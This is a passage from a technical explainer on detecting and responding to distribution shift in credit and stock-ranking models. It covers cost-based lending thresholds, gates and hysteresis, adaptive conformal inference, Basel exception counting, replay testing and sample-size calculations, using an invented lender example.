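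Sanderink also compared the gate with a VIX rule in eight periods between 2018 and 2024, five of them crises. The gate was right in seven periods and the VIX rule in five, but each was right in four of the five crises. The scoring was crude because it used averages over each period. The gate counted as correctly active in 2018 although it would have stopped trading on 62% of days, and it counted as missing the meme-stock crisis of 2021 although it would have stopped trading on 73%.

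All three of the VIX rule's errors were false alarms in periods with very high percentiles, and those percentiles look doubtful. Sanderink gives an average percentile of 97 for the first half of 2023, which would mean the index was higher than on almost every day of the previous year, but it was mostly lower than in 2022. Until someone explains this, the comparison is weak evidence against using the VIX.

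Two other signals did little. One came from a three-state hidden Markov model that Sanderink fitted to market data. Sanderink gave its output to a second model that predicts the ranker's error on each stock. Adding these features lowered the correlation between predicted and actual errors by 0.00009, and substituting them for the existing market features lowered it by 0.00063. Sanderink had decided in advance to ignore changes smaller than 0.005. The existing features already included market volatility, which may have provided most of the information in the hidden states. The test only covered predicting errors on individual stocks, so it doesn't show whether the hidden states could have worked as a gate for the whole strategy.

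Disagreement between the two rankers gave no advance warning. Sanderink used it to predict whether recent success would fall into its lowest 30% after 5, 10 or 15 trading days, and the AUROCs were 0.512, 0.497 and 0.490 respectively. Input drift predicted this better, with AUROCs of 0.626 to 0.640. But at the ten-day horizon, the AUROC for its largest component, drift in the stocks' features, fell from 0.655 in the development period to 0.543 afterwards.

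### Persistence and prediction

The gate's 0.721 is less impressive than it looks. The gate score averages the outcomes of past rankings and is tested on whether the latest of those outcomes is good. Outcomes on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.87, in large part because their 20-day returns share 19 days.

A trader needs to know whether today's ranking will work. When Sanderink tested how well the gate score predicted failures of the same day's rankings, whose outcomes were still unknown, its AUROC fell to 0.523. Recent success alone had an AUROC of 0.519. Sanderink accepts that the higher AUROC measures persistence and shows little forecasting skill.

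The test with known outcomes may also have put the volatility signals at a disadvantage, because it compared each day's volatility with rankings made 20 trading days earlier. When Sanderink grouped days by the VIX percentile on the day of the ranking, the median correlation between rankings and returns was 0.182 in the lowest third and 0.071 in the highest, so the model's success had some connection with market conditions.

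Recent success is a useful guide to the present only if regimes last longer than the label delay. Suppose the loans that have just matured show that the economy was in recession six months ago. If a recession continues each month with probability 0.90, the chance that it has lasted without a break is 0.90⁶, or 53%. If we use the signal from missed payments, which has a delay of only two months, the chance is 81%.

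### When regime information makes forecasts worse

Lee's audit examined forecasts that change with estimated regime probabilities. It covered six stock-market factors in the United States, Europe, Japan and the rest of developed Asia-Pacific. A factor is the return on a portfolio such as cheap shares minus expensive ones. For every pair of factors, Lee tested whether adding one factor's history improved forecasts of the other. Some forecasts used three-state hidden Markov models, and others used no regimes. An earlier version had claimed that the relation between two factors gave advance warning. Lee replaced that claim, and notes that a model using nine days of past data doesn't necessarily give nine days' warning.

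Lee made 2,400 comparisons on data from January 2025 to August 2026. Adding a factor's history appeared to help in 1,003 of them, but no comparison gave a statistically clear result in either direction. The statistical method was so cautious that it also missed real improvements in simulated data, so these results don't show that the history was worthless. The comparisons also don't show whether using regimes was better than ignoring them, because they measured only the value of the history.

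Lee's simulations are more informative because the best possible forecast was known. In one, a hidden state affected the outcome, and a yes-or-no signal reported that state but was wrong 10% of the time. A forecaster who knew how the data arose could have used the signal to reduce the mean squared error by 0.071, but the fitted hidden Markov models increased it by about 0.049. When the signal was wrong 30% of the time, the possible reduction was 0.017 and the models increased the error by 0.022 to 0.033.

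These models treated the yes-or-no signal as a measurement with bell-shaped noise. In a follow-up with new simulations, Lee compared that assumption with one that suited the signal. At a 10% error rate, assuming bell-shaped noise increased the mean squared error by 0.059, while the suitable assumption reduced it by 0.064, close to the 0.068 reduction that was possible. At a 30% error rate, the two versions did about equally well. The follow-up also gave both versions a coefficient that a real forecaster would have to estimate, so the wrong assumption about noise may not fully explain the original failure.

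The lender could make the same mistake with an indicator such as whether interest rates rose this month. Before it lets a filter change the weights of its ensemble members, it should replay past years using only the information available at the time and compare the resulting Brier score with that of equal weights. If the filter doesn't improve the score, the lender can still lend more cautiously when the probability of recession is high.

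## Setting limits for each regime

The lender's filter estimates the probability of recession each month. Whether the lender should stop lending at a given probability depends on how much it would lose by lending in a recession and how much it would give up by stopping in a normal month.

### A threshold from costs

In this invented example, the lender gains 8 on each loan of 100 that a borrower repays and loses 92 on each default. At a default rate of 5%, it earns an average of 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 92 = 3 per loan. It breaks even at 8% and loses an average of 2 per loan at 10%.

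If the probability of recession is p, the expected profit on a loan is

3(1 − p) − 2p = 3 − 5p

so the lender should stop when p exceeds 0.6. In the earlier example, two jumps in jobless claims raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.40 and then to 0.79. The lender should carry on after the first jump, when it expects to earn 1 a loan, and stop after the second, when it expects to lose 0.95.

The threshold is above one half because stopping in a normal month forgoes a profit of 3 per loan, while lending in a recession loses only 2. In general, the threshold is G ÷ (G + L), where G is the profit on a loan in normal times and L is the loss on a loan in a recession. The threshold depends heavily on L, which the lender may have observed only once or twice.

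| Default rate in a recession | Loss per loan | Stop when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 2 | 0.60 |
| 12% | 4 | 0.43 |
| 15% | 7 | 0.30 |

If the lender considers 10% and 15% equally likely, its expected loss is 4.5 a loan and the threshold is 0.40.

When applicants differ in risk, the lender can tighten its limit without stopping altogether. Suppose a recession doubles every applicant's risk. An applicant with a normal risk of r then has an expected risk of r(1 + p), and the loan is worth making if that is below the break-even rate:

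r < 8% ÷ (1 + p)

The highest acceptable normal risk is 8% when the probability of a recession is 0, 5.7% when it is 0.40, 4.5% when it is 0.79 and 4% when it is 1. Applicants with a normal risk below 4% are profitable at every recession probability.

### Gates, caps, scaling and fallbacks

A gate allows either full lending or none. A cap reduces only the most doubtful loans, such as those for which the ensemble's predictions differ most. With continuous scaling, the lender shrinks all its lending as the probability of recession rises. With a fallback, it replaces the models with another way of deciding, such as an underwriter's judgment.

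The table compares them for applicants whose default risk is 5% in normal times. The cap cuts loans by 30% for the most doubtful 15% of applicants, and scaling reduces each loan to a share 1 − p of the usual amount. The underwriter costs 1 per application and rejects 30% of applicants, including 58% of those who would default. The default rate among approved applicants is therefore 3% in normal times and 6% in a recession.

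| Expected profit per application | p = 0.10 | p = 0.40 | p = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.50 | 1.00 | −0.95 |
| Gate at 0.6 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Cap on the most doubtful 15% | 2.39 | 0.96 | −0.91 |
| Continuous scaling | 2.25 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Underwriter | 2.29 | 1.66 | 0.84 |

The cap does little because it removes only 4.5% of lending (30% of 15%). The calculation assumes the doubtful applicants are no riskier than the rest, as in a recession that leaves disagreement unchanged. If they were riskier, the cap would help more, but it still couldn't protect the lender from a change that affects everyone.

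Scaling can't beat the gate on expected profit if the filter's probability is right. Each loan adds the same expected amount, so the lender should make all the loans when that amount is positive and none when it is negative. Scaling is useful when the probability may be wrong. If the filter gives 0.40 but the true probability is 0.80, the gate loses 1 per application while scaling loses 0.60. If 0.40 is right, scaling earns 40% less expected profit than the gate.

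With underwriters available, reviewing an application becomes more profitable than approving it automatically once the probability exceeds 0.17. Without them, the lender would keep approving applications at much higher probabilities. If underwriters can handle only 200 applications a month, the lender can send them the most doubtful ones above 0.17, approve the rest automatically up to 0.6, and above 0.6 make only the loans that underwriters approve.

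None of these thresholds protects a lender whose filter misses the recession completely. By the time the first outcomes arrive, the lender has made six months of loans at a loss of 2 each, which comes to 12,000 at 1,000 loans a month. If it can survive a loss of only 9,000, it has to make no more than 750 loans a month even in good years, which reduces its profit by 750 a month.

### A comparison on stocks

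Sanderink compared several of these limits in the stock-ranking simulation. The simulated portfolio bought the ten highest-ranked stocks and bet against the ten lowest-ranked. The gate stopped all trading when the model's recent rankings had done badly. The cap cut a position by 30% if the stock was among the most uncertain 15% that day.

The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return divided by the volatility of its returns, annualized here. The table gives it for the whole period and for a holdout that begins in 2024. The last column shows the largest fall from a peak between March and July 2024. Volatility sizing means taking smaller positions in more volatile stocks.

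| Policy | Sharpe, whole period | Sharpe, holdout | Worst crisis loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, equal positions | 2.730 | 1.650 | 7.4% |
| No gate, volatility sizing | 2.614 | 1.603 | 8.8% |
| Gate, equal positions | 1.928 | −0.322 | 7.4% |
| Gate, volatility sizing | 1.886 | 0.375 | 8.4% |
| Gate, adjusted uncertainty sizing | 1.987 | 0.953 | 6.0% |
| Gate, volatility sizing and cap | 1.877 | 0.925 | 6.7% |

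Sanderink chose the last policy. Compared with no gate and equal positions, it lowers the Sharpe ratio by almost a third but the worst crisis loss by only 0.7 percentage points. The gate alone didn't reduce that loss, which suggests the gate was open when the portfolio took the losing positions.

Some of the fall in the Sharpe ratio comes from trading less often. The gate stopped trading on 47.2% of days. A gate that traded in a random 52.8% of months would reduce an ungated ratio of 2.730 to about 1.74, because the idle months lower the average return by more than they lower the volatility. With equal positions, Sanderink's gate achieved 1.928, only a little better than the random gate.

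The holdout ratios use five complete months and the crisis losses use three, too few to rank the gated policies. The whole-period figures use 90 months. Sanderink's earlier preprint gives the chosen policy a whole-period ratio of 1.877 in the abstract but 0.884 in the introduction.

Sanderink argues against shrinking positions in proportion to uncertainty. The model's uncertainty about a stock had a correlation of 0.616 with the strength of its prediction, so such a rule would shrink the positions with the strongest predictions. Part of this correlation arises because the study measures error as the distance between a stock's predicted and actual rank. If actual ranks were random, the prediction would be off by half the list on average for a stock predicted to come first, and by a quarter for one predicted to finish in the middle.

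The best gated policy in every column still used uncertainty to size positions, after statistically removing the part that other variables explained. Sanderink preferred the cap because it is easier to interpret and has fixed settings. That is reasonable with so few months of data, but the results don't show that the cap works better.

Continuous scaling of the whole portfolio had a holdout ratio of −0.34, compared with 0.925 for the chosen policy. Sanderink concludes that a gate is better, because scaling kept positions small during the recovery in 2024. But the gate with equal positions scored −0.322, almost the same as scaling, so the chosen policy's advantage may come from volatility sizing and the cap. Scaling also reduced the worst crisis loss by about 60%, far more than any policy in the table, so a user who mainly wants to avoid large losses might prefer it.

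### What the stock gate avoided

Sanderink reports that the gate had 80.0% precision and 64.0% recall, and that 66% of days were good, meaning that the latest rankings with known outcomes had worked. These rates are enough to work out what happened on 100 typical days.

| | Good days | Bad days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded | 42 | 11 | 53 |
| Sat out | 24 | 23 | 47 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

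Of the 53 days the gate allowed, 42 were good, which is 80%. Those 42 are 64% of all the good days, so both published rates match these counts. Sanderink calls the 80.0% "bad-day precision", which would mean that 80% of the days the gate blocked were bad. That would require about 38 bad days, but there were only 34 in total. About half the blocked days were good.

Sitting out good days can still be worthwhile if it also avoids large losses on bad ones, but Sanderink's results give little sign of such losses. When the gate score was lowest, the average correlation between rankings and returns was −0.011, compared with 0.153 when it was highest. The rankings were therefore useless on average in the worst conditions, but hardly harmful.

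The correlation is also an imperfect guide to profit, because it covers every stock in the ranking while the portfolio holds only 20. Its median in the holdout was 0.017, yet the ungated portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.650. Sanderink acknowledges this conflict and describes the lost return as the price of insurance. The gate might be worth more to an investor who could move the idle money into another strategy.

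The lender should watch for the same mismatch. If defaults rise from 5% to 7%, its CUSUM will raise an alarm and its models will be clearly miscalibrated, but each loan will still earn 1 on average. The alarm is a good reason to correct the probabilities and call in underwriters. Stopping would make sense only if the lender expected defaults to pass 8%.

A gate can react too slowly, as Sanderink found when monitoring a later version of the model in April 2026. After a tariff announcement on 2 April, one week's rankings had a correlation of −0.604 with returns, but the gate score was 0.330, above the cutoff of 0.20. The score fell to 0.247 the next week but never dropped to the cutoff. A separate rule, which required both poor recent rankings and a large change in the inputs, cut positions to about 15% of their normal size on 13 April. Sanderink presents this single episode, with four weekly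 signals, only as an illustration.

### Starting again after a stop

If the lender stops when the probability reaches 0.6 and restarts as soon as it falls below 0.6, small changes in the evidence can make the lender switch repeatedly. Sanderink cites a 2017 warning by Nystrup and colleagues that switching too often can forfeit the gains from a recovery. Switching also leads brokers to take their business elsewhere and requires staff to reopen applications.

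The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using a lower threshold for restarting than for stopping. Suppose each restart costs the lender 1,000, or 1 per loan in a normal month. To recover that cost within one month, the lender should restart only when 3 − 5p is at least 1, which means p is 0.4 or less.

| Month | Probability of recession | One threshold at 0.6 | Stop above 0.6, restart at 0.4 |
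|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | Stopped | Stopped |
| 2 | 0.58 | Lending | Stopped |
| 3 | 0.64 | Stopped | Stopped |
| 4 | 0.57 | Lending | Stopped |
| 5 | 0.62 | Stopped | Stopped |
| 6 | 0.38 | Lending | Lending |

With one threshold, the lender pays for three restarts and expects to earn only 250 in total from lending in months 2 and 4. With hysteresis, it gives up that 250 but saves 2,000 in restart costs. Because restarting later costs money, the lender also has a reason to let the probability rise slightly above 0.6 before stopping.

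When Sanderink combined the slow score with input drift, hysteresis reduced the false-alarm rate from a baseline of 11.2% to 5.8%. Stopping whenever either signal fired raised the rate to 18.0%.

The lender could also require a minimum pause, for example three months, or restart in stages. Lending half the usual amount for the first two months would limit losses if the recovery proved false, but the lender would give up some profit if it was real.

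Restarting is harder when the limit depends on outcomes. An investor can still check how the rankings perform while the gate is closed, because stock prices are public, but the lender never learns whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid. If it stops lending completely, its last outcomes will come from the recession, so it can never restart under a rule that requires better ones.

It can avoid this by still lending to a few randomly chosen applicants. At 50 loans a month, it would make 300 in six months and expect 15 defaults if conditions were normal or 30 if the recession continued. These counts typically vary by about four or five by chance, so it could usually tell the two cases apart. The loans would cost it about 600 if the recession continued. The applicants have to be chosen at random because choosing the safest ones would make the economy look healthier than it was.

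### A limit that adjusts to its own errors

The lender can also set the limit directly from recent errors. Conformal prediction adds a margin around a model's predictions so that the ranges contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. For a 90% rate, it uses the margin that would have covered 90% of past errors. This works if past and new cases come from the same source, but under distribution shift they don't.

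Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the margin after every outcome. If α is the share of misses the user will accept, the method keeps a working value αₜ and updates it with

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. The next range uses the margin that would have covered a share 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past errors. A miss lowers the working value and widens the range, and a success narrows it slightly. The step size γ controls how fast this happens.

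In this invented run, γ is 0.05, and the lender wants an upper limit that the monthly default rate exceeds in only 10% of months. In past good years, the monthly rate averaged 5% and typically varied by one percentage point. The recession loans begin to mature in month 2.

| Month | αₜ | Upper limit | Observed rate | Miss? | Next αₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 6.3% | 5.4% | No | 0.105 |
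| 2 | 0.105 | 6.3% | 10.0% | Yes | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 6.6% | 9.8% | Yes | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 7.2% | 10.3% | Yes | −0.030 |
| 5 | −0.030 | None | 9.9% | No | −0.025 |

If the lender makes loans only while the upper limit is below its break-even rate of 8%, it stops lending after the third miss. The method never produces a useful limit near 10%, because the record of good years contains no errors that large. Once the working value falls below zero, the range includes every possible rate. The lender could get a finite limit again by adding the recession months to its record.

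The method guarantees the average miss rate over a long period, whatever the data do:

1. Below zero, the range covers everything, so no further miss can lower αₜ. It therefore never falls below −γ, and for a similar reason it never rises above 1 + γ.
2. After T rounds, αₜ has changed by γ × (αT − number of misses).
3. Because αₜ stays within fixed bounds, the number of misses can't move far from αT.

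If αₜ starts at 0.1 and the target is also 10%, the average miss rate after T outcomes differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ) ÷ (γT). Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005, which limits the difference to about 18 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.8 after 10,000. With the lender's γ of 0.05, the limit is still 32 points after 60 months. A γ of 0.005 would also be too slow for monthly data, because αₜ would take 23 misses in a row to fall from 0.1 to below zero.

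### How average coverage hides a bad regime

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only "on average over the stream of data". Suppose the lender's limit fails in 6 of 60 months, the intended 10%. If five of those failures come in a six-month recession, the limit fails in 83% of recession months and 2% of the others. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge that when the data come from hidden states, the miss rate within one state can differ from the target.

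The method can also reach its target without giving useful limits. If the recession in the example continued and the lender never updated its record of errors, each finite limit would fail and lower αₜ by 0.045. It would then take nine months of unlimited ranges to raise αₜ by the same amount. The limit would be right in nine months out of ten, but the lender would learn nothing from it in those nine months.

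An even simpler example, using individual loans, is a model that predicts every borrower will repay. It is correct for 95% of borrowers in good years and 90% in the recession, so it meets a 90% accuracy target in both. Yet it misses every default, and its predictions don't change when defaults double.

Gibbs and Candès tested their adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and report that it performed well on all of them. They plot four for which a fixed margin clearly failed, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. In those plots, the adaptive method's coverage stayed close to 90%, varying about as much as chance would produce. But they measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so the average could hide a failure lasting a few weeks.

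How the user measures errors also matters. In the main test, Gibbs and Candès divided each error by the predicted volatility, which kept typical errors similar in calm and turbulent periods. Without that step, coverage swung much further from 90%. An error of one percentage point is more surprising in a large region than in a small one, so the lender should scale errors by the number of loans.

The method also assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction, and Gibbs and Candès leave delayed outcomes as an open problem. The lender could keep six working values and use them in rotation, as with its ensemble weights, but each would then be updated with only two outcomes a year.

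### Auditing the model on new cases

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures within a single population that are hidden by average coverage. In its example, a model has memorised 90% of the cases it is given and fails on the rest. Its average coverage can be 90% even though it is unreliable on every new case.

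Their method leaves the old model unchanged and uses a small labelled sample from the new population. It trains a second model, the audit model, on part of that sample to predict whether the old model will be right, and uses the rest for calibration. For each new case, it produces a prediction set, a list of the outcomes that remain plausible. The lender could send an applicant to an underwriter whenever the set contains both repayment and default.

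One version replaces the old model's probabilities with the audit model's. If the old model predicts repayment and the audit model gives that prediction a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 70% for repayment and 30% for default. Conformal calibration then guarantees coverage on average, but not for the hardest cases.

The other version sorts cases by the audit model's score, using thresholds such as 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and calibrates the sets so that coverage holds on both sides of each threshold. The guarantee weakens if the audit model puts cases on the wrong side. For a truly unreliable group, coverage can fall short of the target by up to

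(1 + α) × (share of all cases on the wrong side) ÷ (group's share of all cases)

If α is 0.1, a group makes up 10% of cases, and 2% of all cases are sorted onto the wrong side, the shortfall can be as much as 22 percentage points. A 90% target would then guarantee only 68%. Sorting mistakes weaken the guarantee most for small groups, and the group most in need of protection is often small.

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data and on image collections, including the Camelyon17 slides. For the slides, 90% of cases came from the hospital where the old model was trained and 10% from another. Every method achieved about 90% coverage on average, but standard conformal prediction fell well short of that on cases where the old model was unreliable. The audit methods covered more of those cases without making the sets much larger overall. Retraining the old model on the small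 sample gave larger sets that didn't distinguish well between reliable and unreliable cases.

The calibration sample has to come from the same population as the new cases, so the method suits a shift that has already happened better than one still under way. Zhou and colleagues leave a version for continuously changing data to future work. Two of the researchers work for the American bank Capital One, but none of these tests used loan data.

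In the lender's recession, predictions of repayment are right 90% of the time instead of 95%. An audit model trained only on recession loans would correct the probability of default to 10%, but only after the six-month delay. Training it on a mix of normal and recession loans would give every applicant a probability between 5% and 10%, because applicants' records don't differ between the two regimes.

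### Counting exceptions at banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, introduced a limit of this kind for banks' trading models in 1996. A bank's model estimates a daily loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of trading days. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception. The number of exceptions in the last 250 trading days puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone, and a worse zone means a higher multiplier in the formula for the capital the bank must hold.

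The table gives the original multipliers. A later version of the standard uses multipliers from 1.5 to 2, and countries have adopted it at different times. The last two columns are binomial probabilities, which assume that exceptions are independent.

| Exceptions | Zone | Original multiplier | Correct model | Model with exceptions on 2% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
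| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4–3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A correct model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone, while a model with twice the intended exception rate has a 44% chance of staying in it. With only 250 days of data, no choice of boundary would fix both problems. Raising the penalty in steps at least keeps the harm from a false alarm small, whereas blocking the model entirely would not.

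In a crisis, exceptions come in clusters, so a bank can move quickly from green to red. The multiplier rises only after losses have reduced the bank's capital. The bank may respond by selling assets in a falling market, which can make the crisis worse. A lender that tightens its limits only after borrowers default has a similar problem.

The lender could count exceptions, the months in which defaults exceed a limit that a correct model would breach 10% of the time. If it stopped after four exceptions in 12 months, a correct model would trigger the rule in about 2.6% of 12-month periods, assuming that months are independent. In the recession, the lender would stop after 9,000 loans, once the outcomes from the first four months had arrived. The CUSUM would raise an alarm after 6,000 because it measures how far defaults exceed the expected rate, whereas under the exception rule a month with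 6.4% defaults counts the same as one with 10%.

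## Testing the combined system

The lender chose the settings for its ensemble, monitors and limits separately, but they affect each other. For example, a gate that stops lending also cuts off the outcomes that the CUSUM needs. The lender therefore has to test all three together, on a past recession if it has records of one.

### Replaying a past recession

A fair replay has four steps:

1. Write down every threshold, half-life and restart rule, and the measure of success, before looking at the test period.
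2. Hold out a whole regime, so that the training data contain no loans from the test recession.
3. Go through the test period month by month, giving the system only what the lender would have known at the time.
4. Run the same ensemble over the same months without monitors or limits, and compare the profits and the worst losses.

Holding out random loans instead of a whole regime can hide the problem completely. Suppose the lender has records from four good years with a 5% default rate and one recession year with 10%, and applicants look the same throughout. A model trained on a random 80% of these loans predicts 6% for everyone, and 6% of the held-out loans default. The model looks calibrated, although it is wrong in both regimes. If the lender holds out the recession year instead, the model predicts 5%, but 10% of the held-out loans default.

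Yu and colleagues held out whole groups in their benchmark of accuracy estimators. For several image collections, they trained on all but one visual style or camera location and tested on the one left out. For three others, they chose the test subgroup in advance, using the one that earlier studies had found hardest.

In the replay, the outcome of a January loan has to stay hidden until July. If the script reveals each outcome in the month the loan was made, the CUSUM would raise its alarm after one month of recession lending, and the replay would show a loss of 2,000 instead of the 12,000 the lender would lose with the real delay. Likewise, if the replay starts in January, the models can train only on loans made by the previous June.

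The replay also has to hide the outcomes of loans that the system would have refused. The lender's records contain these outcomes because the lender made the loans, but a system that had stopped lending would not have had this data.

Comparing the system with the undefended ensemble isn't quite enough, because any rule that reduces lending reduces losses in a recession. If the defences cut lending by 20%, the lender should also compare them with a random 20% cut.

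### Removing one defence at a time

To find out which defences help, the lender can repeat the replay with each one switched off in turn. In this invented example, the two defences are the filter that estimates the probability of recession from jobless claims and the CUSUM on defaults. Whichever one stops lending also determines when lending restarts.

The filter stops lending after two months of recession and restarts it two months after the recession ends. It also wrongly stops lending once, for a month. The CUSUM takes six months to stop lending and six to restart it. The table gives total profit over 60 months, assuming, as before, a profit of 3 per loan in normal months, a loss of 2 per loan in a recession, and a cost of 1,000 per restart.

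| | 10-month recession, jobless claims rise | 24-month downturn, jobless claims don't rise |
|---|---|---|
| No defences | 130,000 | 60,000 |
| Both defences | 135,000 | 73,000 |
| Filter only | 135,000 | 56,000 |
| CUSUM only | 119,000 | 77,000 |

The lender has to repeat the removals on several kinds of shift, because each defence covers a failure that the other misses. It would conclude that the CUSUM is useless if it looked only at the first column, where removing the CUSUM changes nothing, and that the filter does harm if it looked only at the second.

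In the short recession, the CUSUM alone does worse than no defences because it stops lending when the recession is more than half over and then misses six good months. But this result depends on the size of the losses. At a 15% default rate, where each loan loses 7, the CUSUM alone would earn 89,000, compared with 80,000 with no defences.

Removing a defence means removing it everywhere it acts. Sanderink's gate score, for example, includes a penalty for disagreement between two rankers. If the lender built its gate the same way and also sent doubtful applicants to underwriters, disagreement would still influence the gate after the reviews were switched off.

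Lee used two tests of whether a factor's history improved forecasts of stock-market factors. One removed the history from the forecasting equation but left it in the model that estimated the regime. The other removed it from every step, including fitting and tuning. In 42 of 240 comparisons, the two tests led to different conclusions about whether the history helped. Complete removal measures more than the effect of the lost information, because refitting the model also changes its estimation errors.

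### Four test shifts

A past recession mixes several kinds of change, but the lender can test each kind separately by altering held-out loans from ordinary months. In the table, "no alarm" means no more alarms than in ordinary months.

| Test shift | How to create it | Input-only monitor | Monitor that uses outcomes | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs, same outcomes | Draw young applicants with short credit histories five times as often, keeping their real outcomes | Alarm | No alarm | More reviews until outcomes match predictions |
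| Same inputs, changed outcomes | Turn a random 5.3% of repaid loans into defaults, which raises the rate from 5% to 10% | No alarm | Alarm when the first outcomes arrive | Tighten after that alarm |
| Subgroup never seen in training | Remove self-employed borrowers from training, then include them in the test | Perhaps a weak alarm | Alarm for that subgroup | Review that subgroup |
| Harmless change | Double the number of applicants without changing the mix | No alarm | No alarm | No change |

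In the first shift, stopping all lending would be a failure, because the models' predictions are still right. The repeated draws reuse the same few borrowers, so they make the change visible but add no independent evidence about it.

The inputs are identical under the second shift, as in the relabelled CIFAR-10 test. If an input-only monitor detects this shift, the test is faulty, because information about the outcomes must have leaked into the inputs.

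Testing with a harmless change can reveal a threshold that works only for one batch size. D3M compares each batch with familiar samples of the same size, so a lender that used a threshold set for 1,000 applicants on a batch of 2,000 could get misleading alarms. The lender should also replay data from an ordinary December if applications change every December.

Artificial shifts make the right response clear, but they can be too easy, as they were for Yu and colleagues' estimators. A system that passes these four tests therefore still needs to be tested with the replay.

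### Subgroups missing from training

*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) is the reason to expect a weak response to the third shift. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories, such as dogs or fungi, then tested them on kinds of dog or fungus that weren't in the training set. The right answer was still one of the known categories. The table shows the results for one network design, with familiar subtypes first and unseen subtypes second. The last column gives the calibration error on unseen subtypes after temperature scaling on familiar ones.

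| Images | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | ECE on unseen, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0% to 60.7% | 93.4% to 82.3% | 0.025 to 0.217 | 0.178 |
| Living things | 89.2% to 56.8% | 93.4% to 84.4% | 0.045 to 0.276 | 0.196 |
| Man-made objects | 84.0% to 45.3% | 88.1% to 71.8% | 0.044 to 0.265 | 0.187 |
| iNaturalist species | 76.2% to 63.6% | 86.6% to 82.9% | 0.103 to 0.193 | 0.083 |

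Accuracy fell much further than confidence in every collection, as it did with all the other designs. For comparison, Su and colleagues distorted familiar images until accuracy fell by as much as it had on unseen subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 percentage points on the distorted images but only 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. A developer who tested only on blurred or noisy images would therefore overestimate how well confidence warns of new subtypes.

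Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs helped little. A minimum-confidence threshold that flagged 5% of familiar images flagged only 12–16% of images from unseen subtypes in the first three collections and 6% in iNaturalist. A score based on distance from the training images in the network's internal representation did slightly worse than chance. Su and colleagues explain that a network trained only on broad categories learns to ignore differences between subtypes, so a new subtype looks like the old ones.

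Accuracy fell much more in some categories than in others. The training set contained 117 kinds of dog but only three kinds of big cat. Accuracy on new kinds fell from 98.7% to 96.0% for dogs and from 96.0% to 5.3% for big cats. Variety seems to matter separately from the amount of data. When Su and colleagues raised the number of subtypes per category from one to four without adding images, the gap in calibration error between familiar and unseen subtypes shrank from 0.31 to 0.23.

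Starting from a network pretrained on ImageNet also reduced the gap, from 0.192 to 0.128. Su and colleagues tested neither ensembles nor tabular data, so the lender can't assume that disagreement among its ensemble's members would perform as badly. The lender may also have an easier task, because an application form often records the subgroup. A rule that sends applicants to an underwriter when their employment type is missing from the training data would catch self-employed applicants without a statistical monitor.

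If the form doesn't record the subgroup, the overall default rate can hide the subgroup's higher rate. Suppose 5% of borrowers belong to an unseen subgroup that defaults at 15%, while everyone else defaults at 5%. The overall rate is then 5.5%, below the 6% at which the CUSUM starts to accumulate. The lender needs to compare predicted and actual defaults by region, broker and type of loan as well as overall.

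### How many outcomes are enough

A test can miss a real change simply because it has too few outcomes. Suppose the error rate is normally p₀ and rises to p₁. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise, a one-sided test needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

independent outcomes. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.359 and 0.252. Their sum divided by 0.05 is 12.2, and its square is about 150.

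| Rise in the default rate | Independent outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 3,100 |
| 5% to 8% | 380 |
| 5% to 10% | 150 |
| 5% to 15% | 43 |

These figures are approximate because defaults come in whole numbers. With exactly 150 loans, the lender would have to set the alarm at 13 defaults to keep false alarms below 5%, and the power would be 75%.

The lender makes 1,000 loans a month, but a single month may not provide the equivalent of 150 independent loans. If the outcomes of loans from the same month have a correlation of 0.01, even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only 100 independent loans.

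Overlapping outcomes similarly reduce the effective sample size. Each outcome in Sanderink's stock study covers 20 trading days, so its 2,218 days contain only about 111 independent blocks, and its 284 holdout days about 14. With 14 independent outcomes, a test for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% would have only 16% power. Collecting 150 blocks would take 3,000 trading days, or almost 12 years.

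Another adjustment uses the correlation φ between one day's value and the next. If that correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, n days are worth about

n × (1 − φ) ÷ (1 + φ)

Sanderink estimated φ at 0.847, which makes 12 days equivalent to one independent day. By this method, the 2,218 days are equivalent to about 184 independent days. Since the two methods disagree, planning with the smaller figure of 111 is safer.

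Sanderink also calculated how long it would take to detect a fall of 0.028 in the correlation between rankings and returns. The target was 30 trading days, but detection would take 60 if each day were independent and 722 with the actual dependence between days. Sanderink concluded that the data were inadequate for deciding when to move money into or out of the strategy.

Simulations by Lee show that dependence in the data can badly weaken a test. Over 416 time steps, a deliberately cautious method detected a strong effect in 67.8% of runs with independent data, but in none of the runs where the data were persistent or changed abruptly.

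### What false alarms cost

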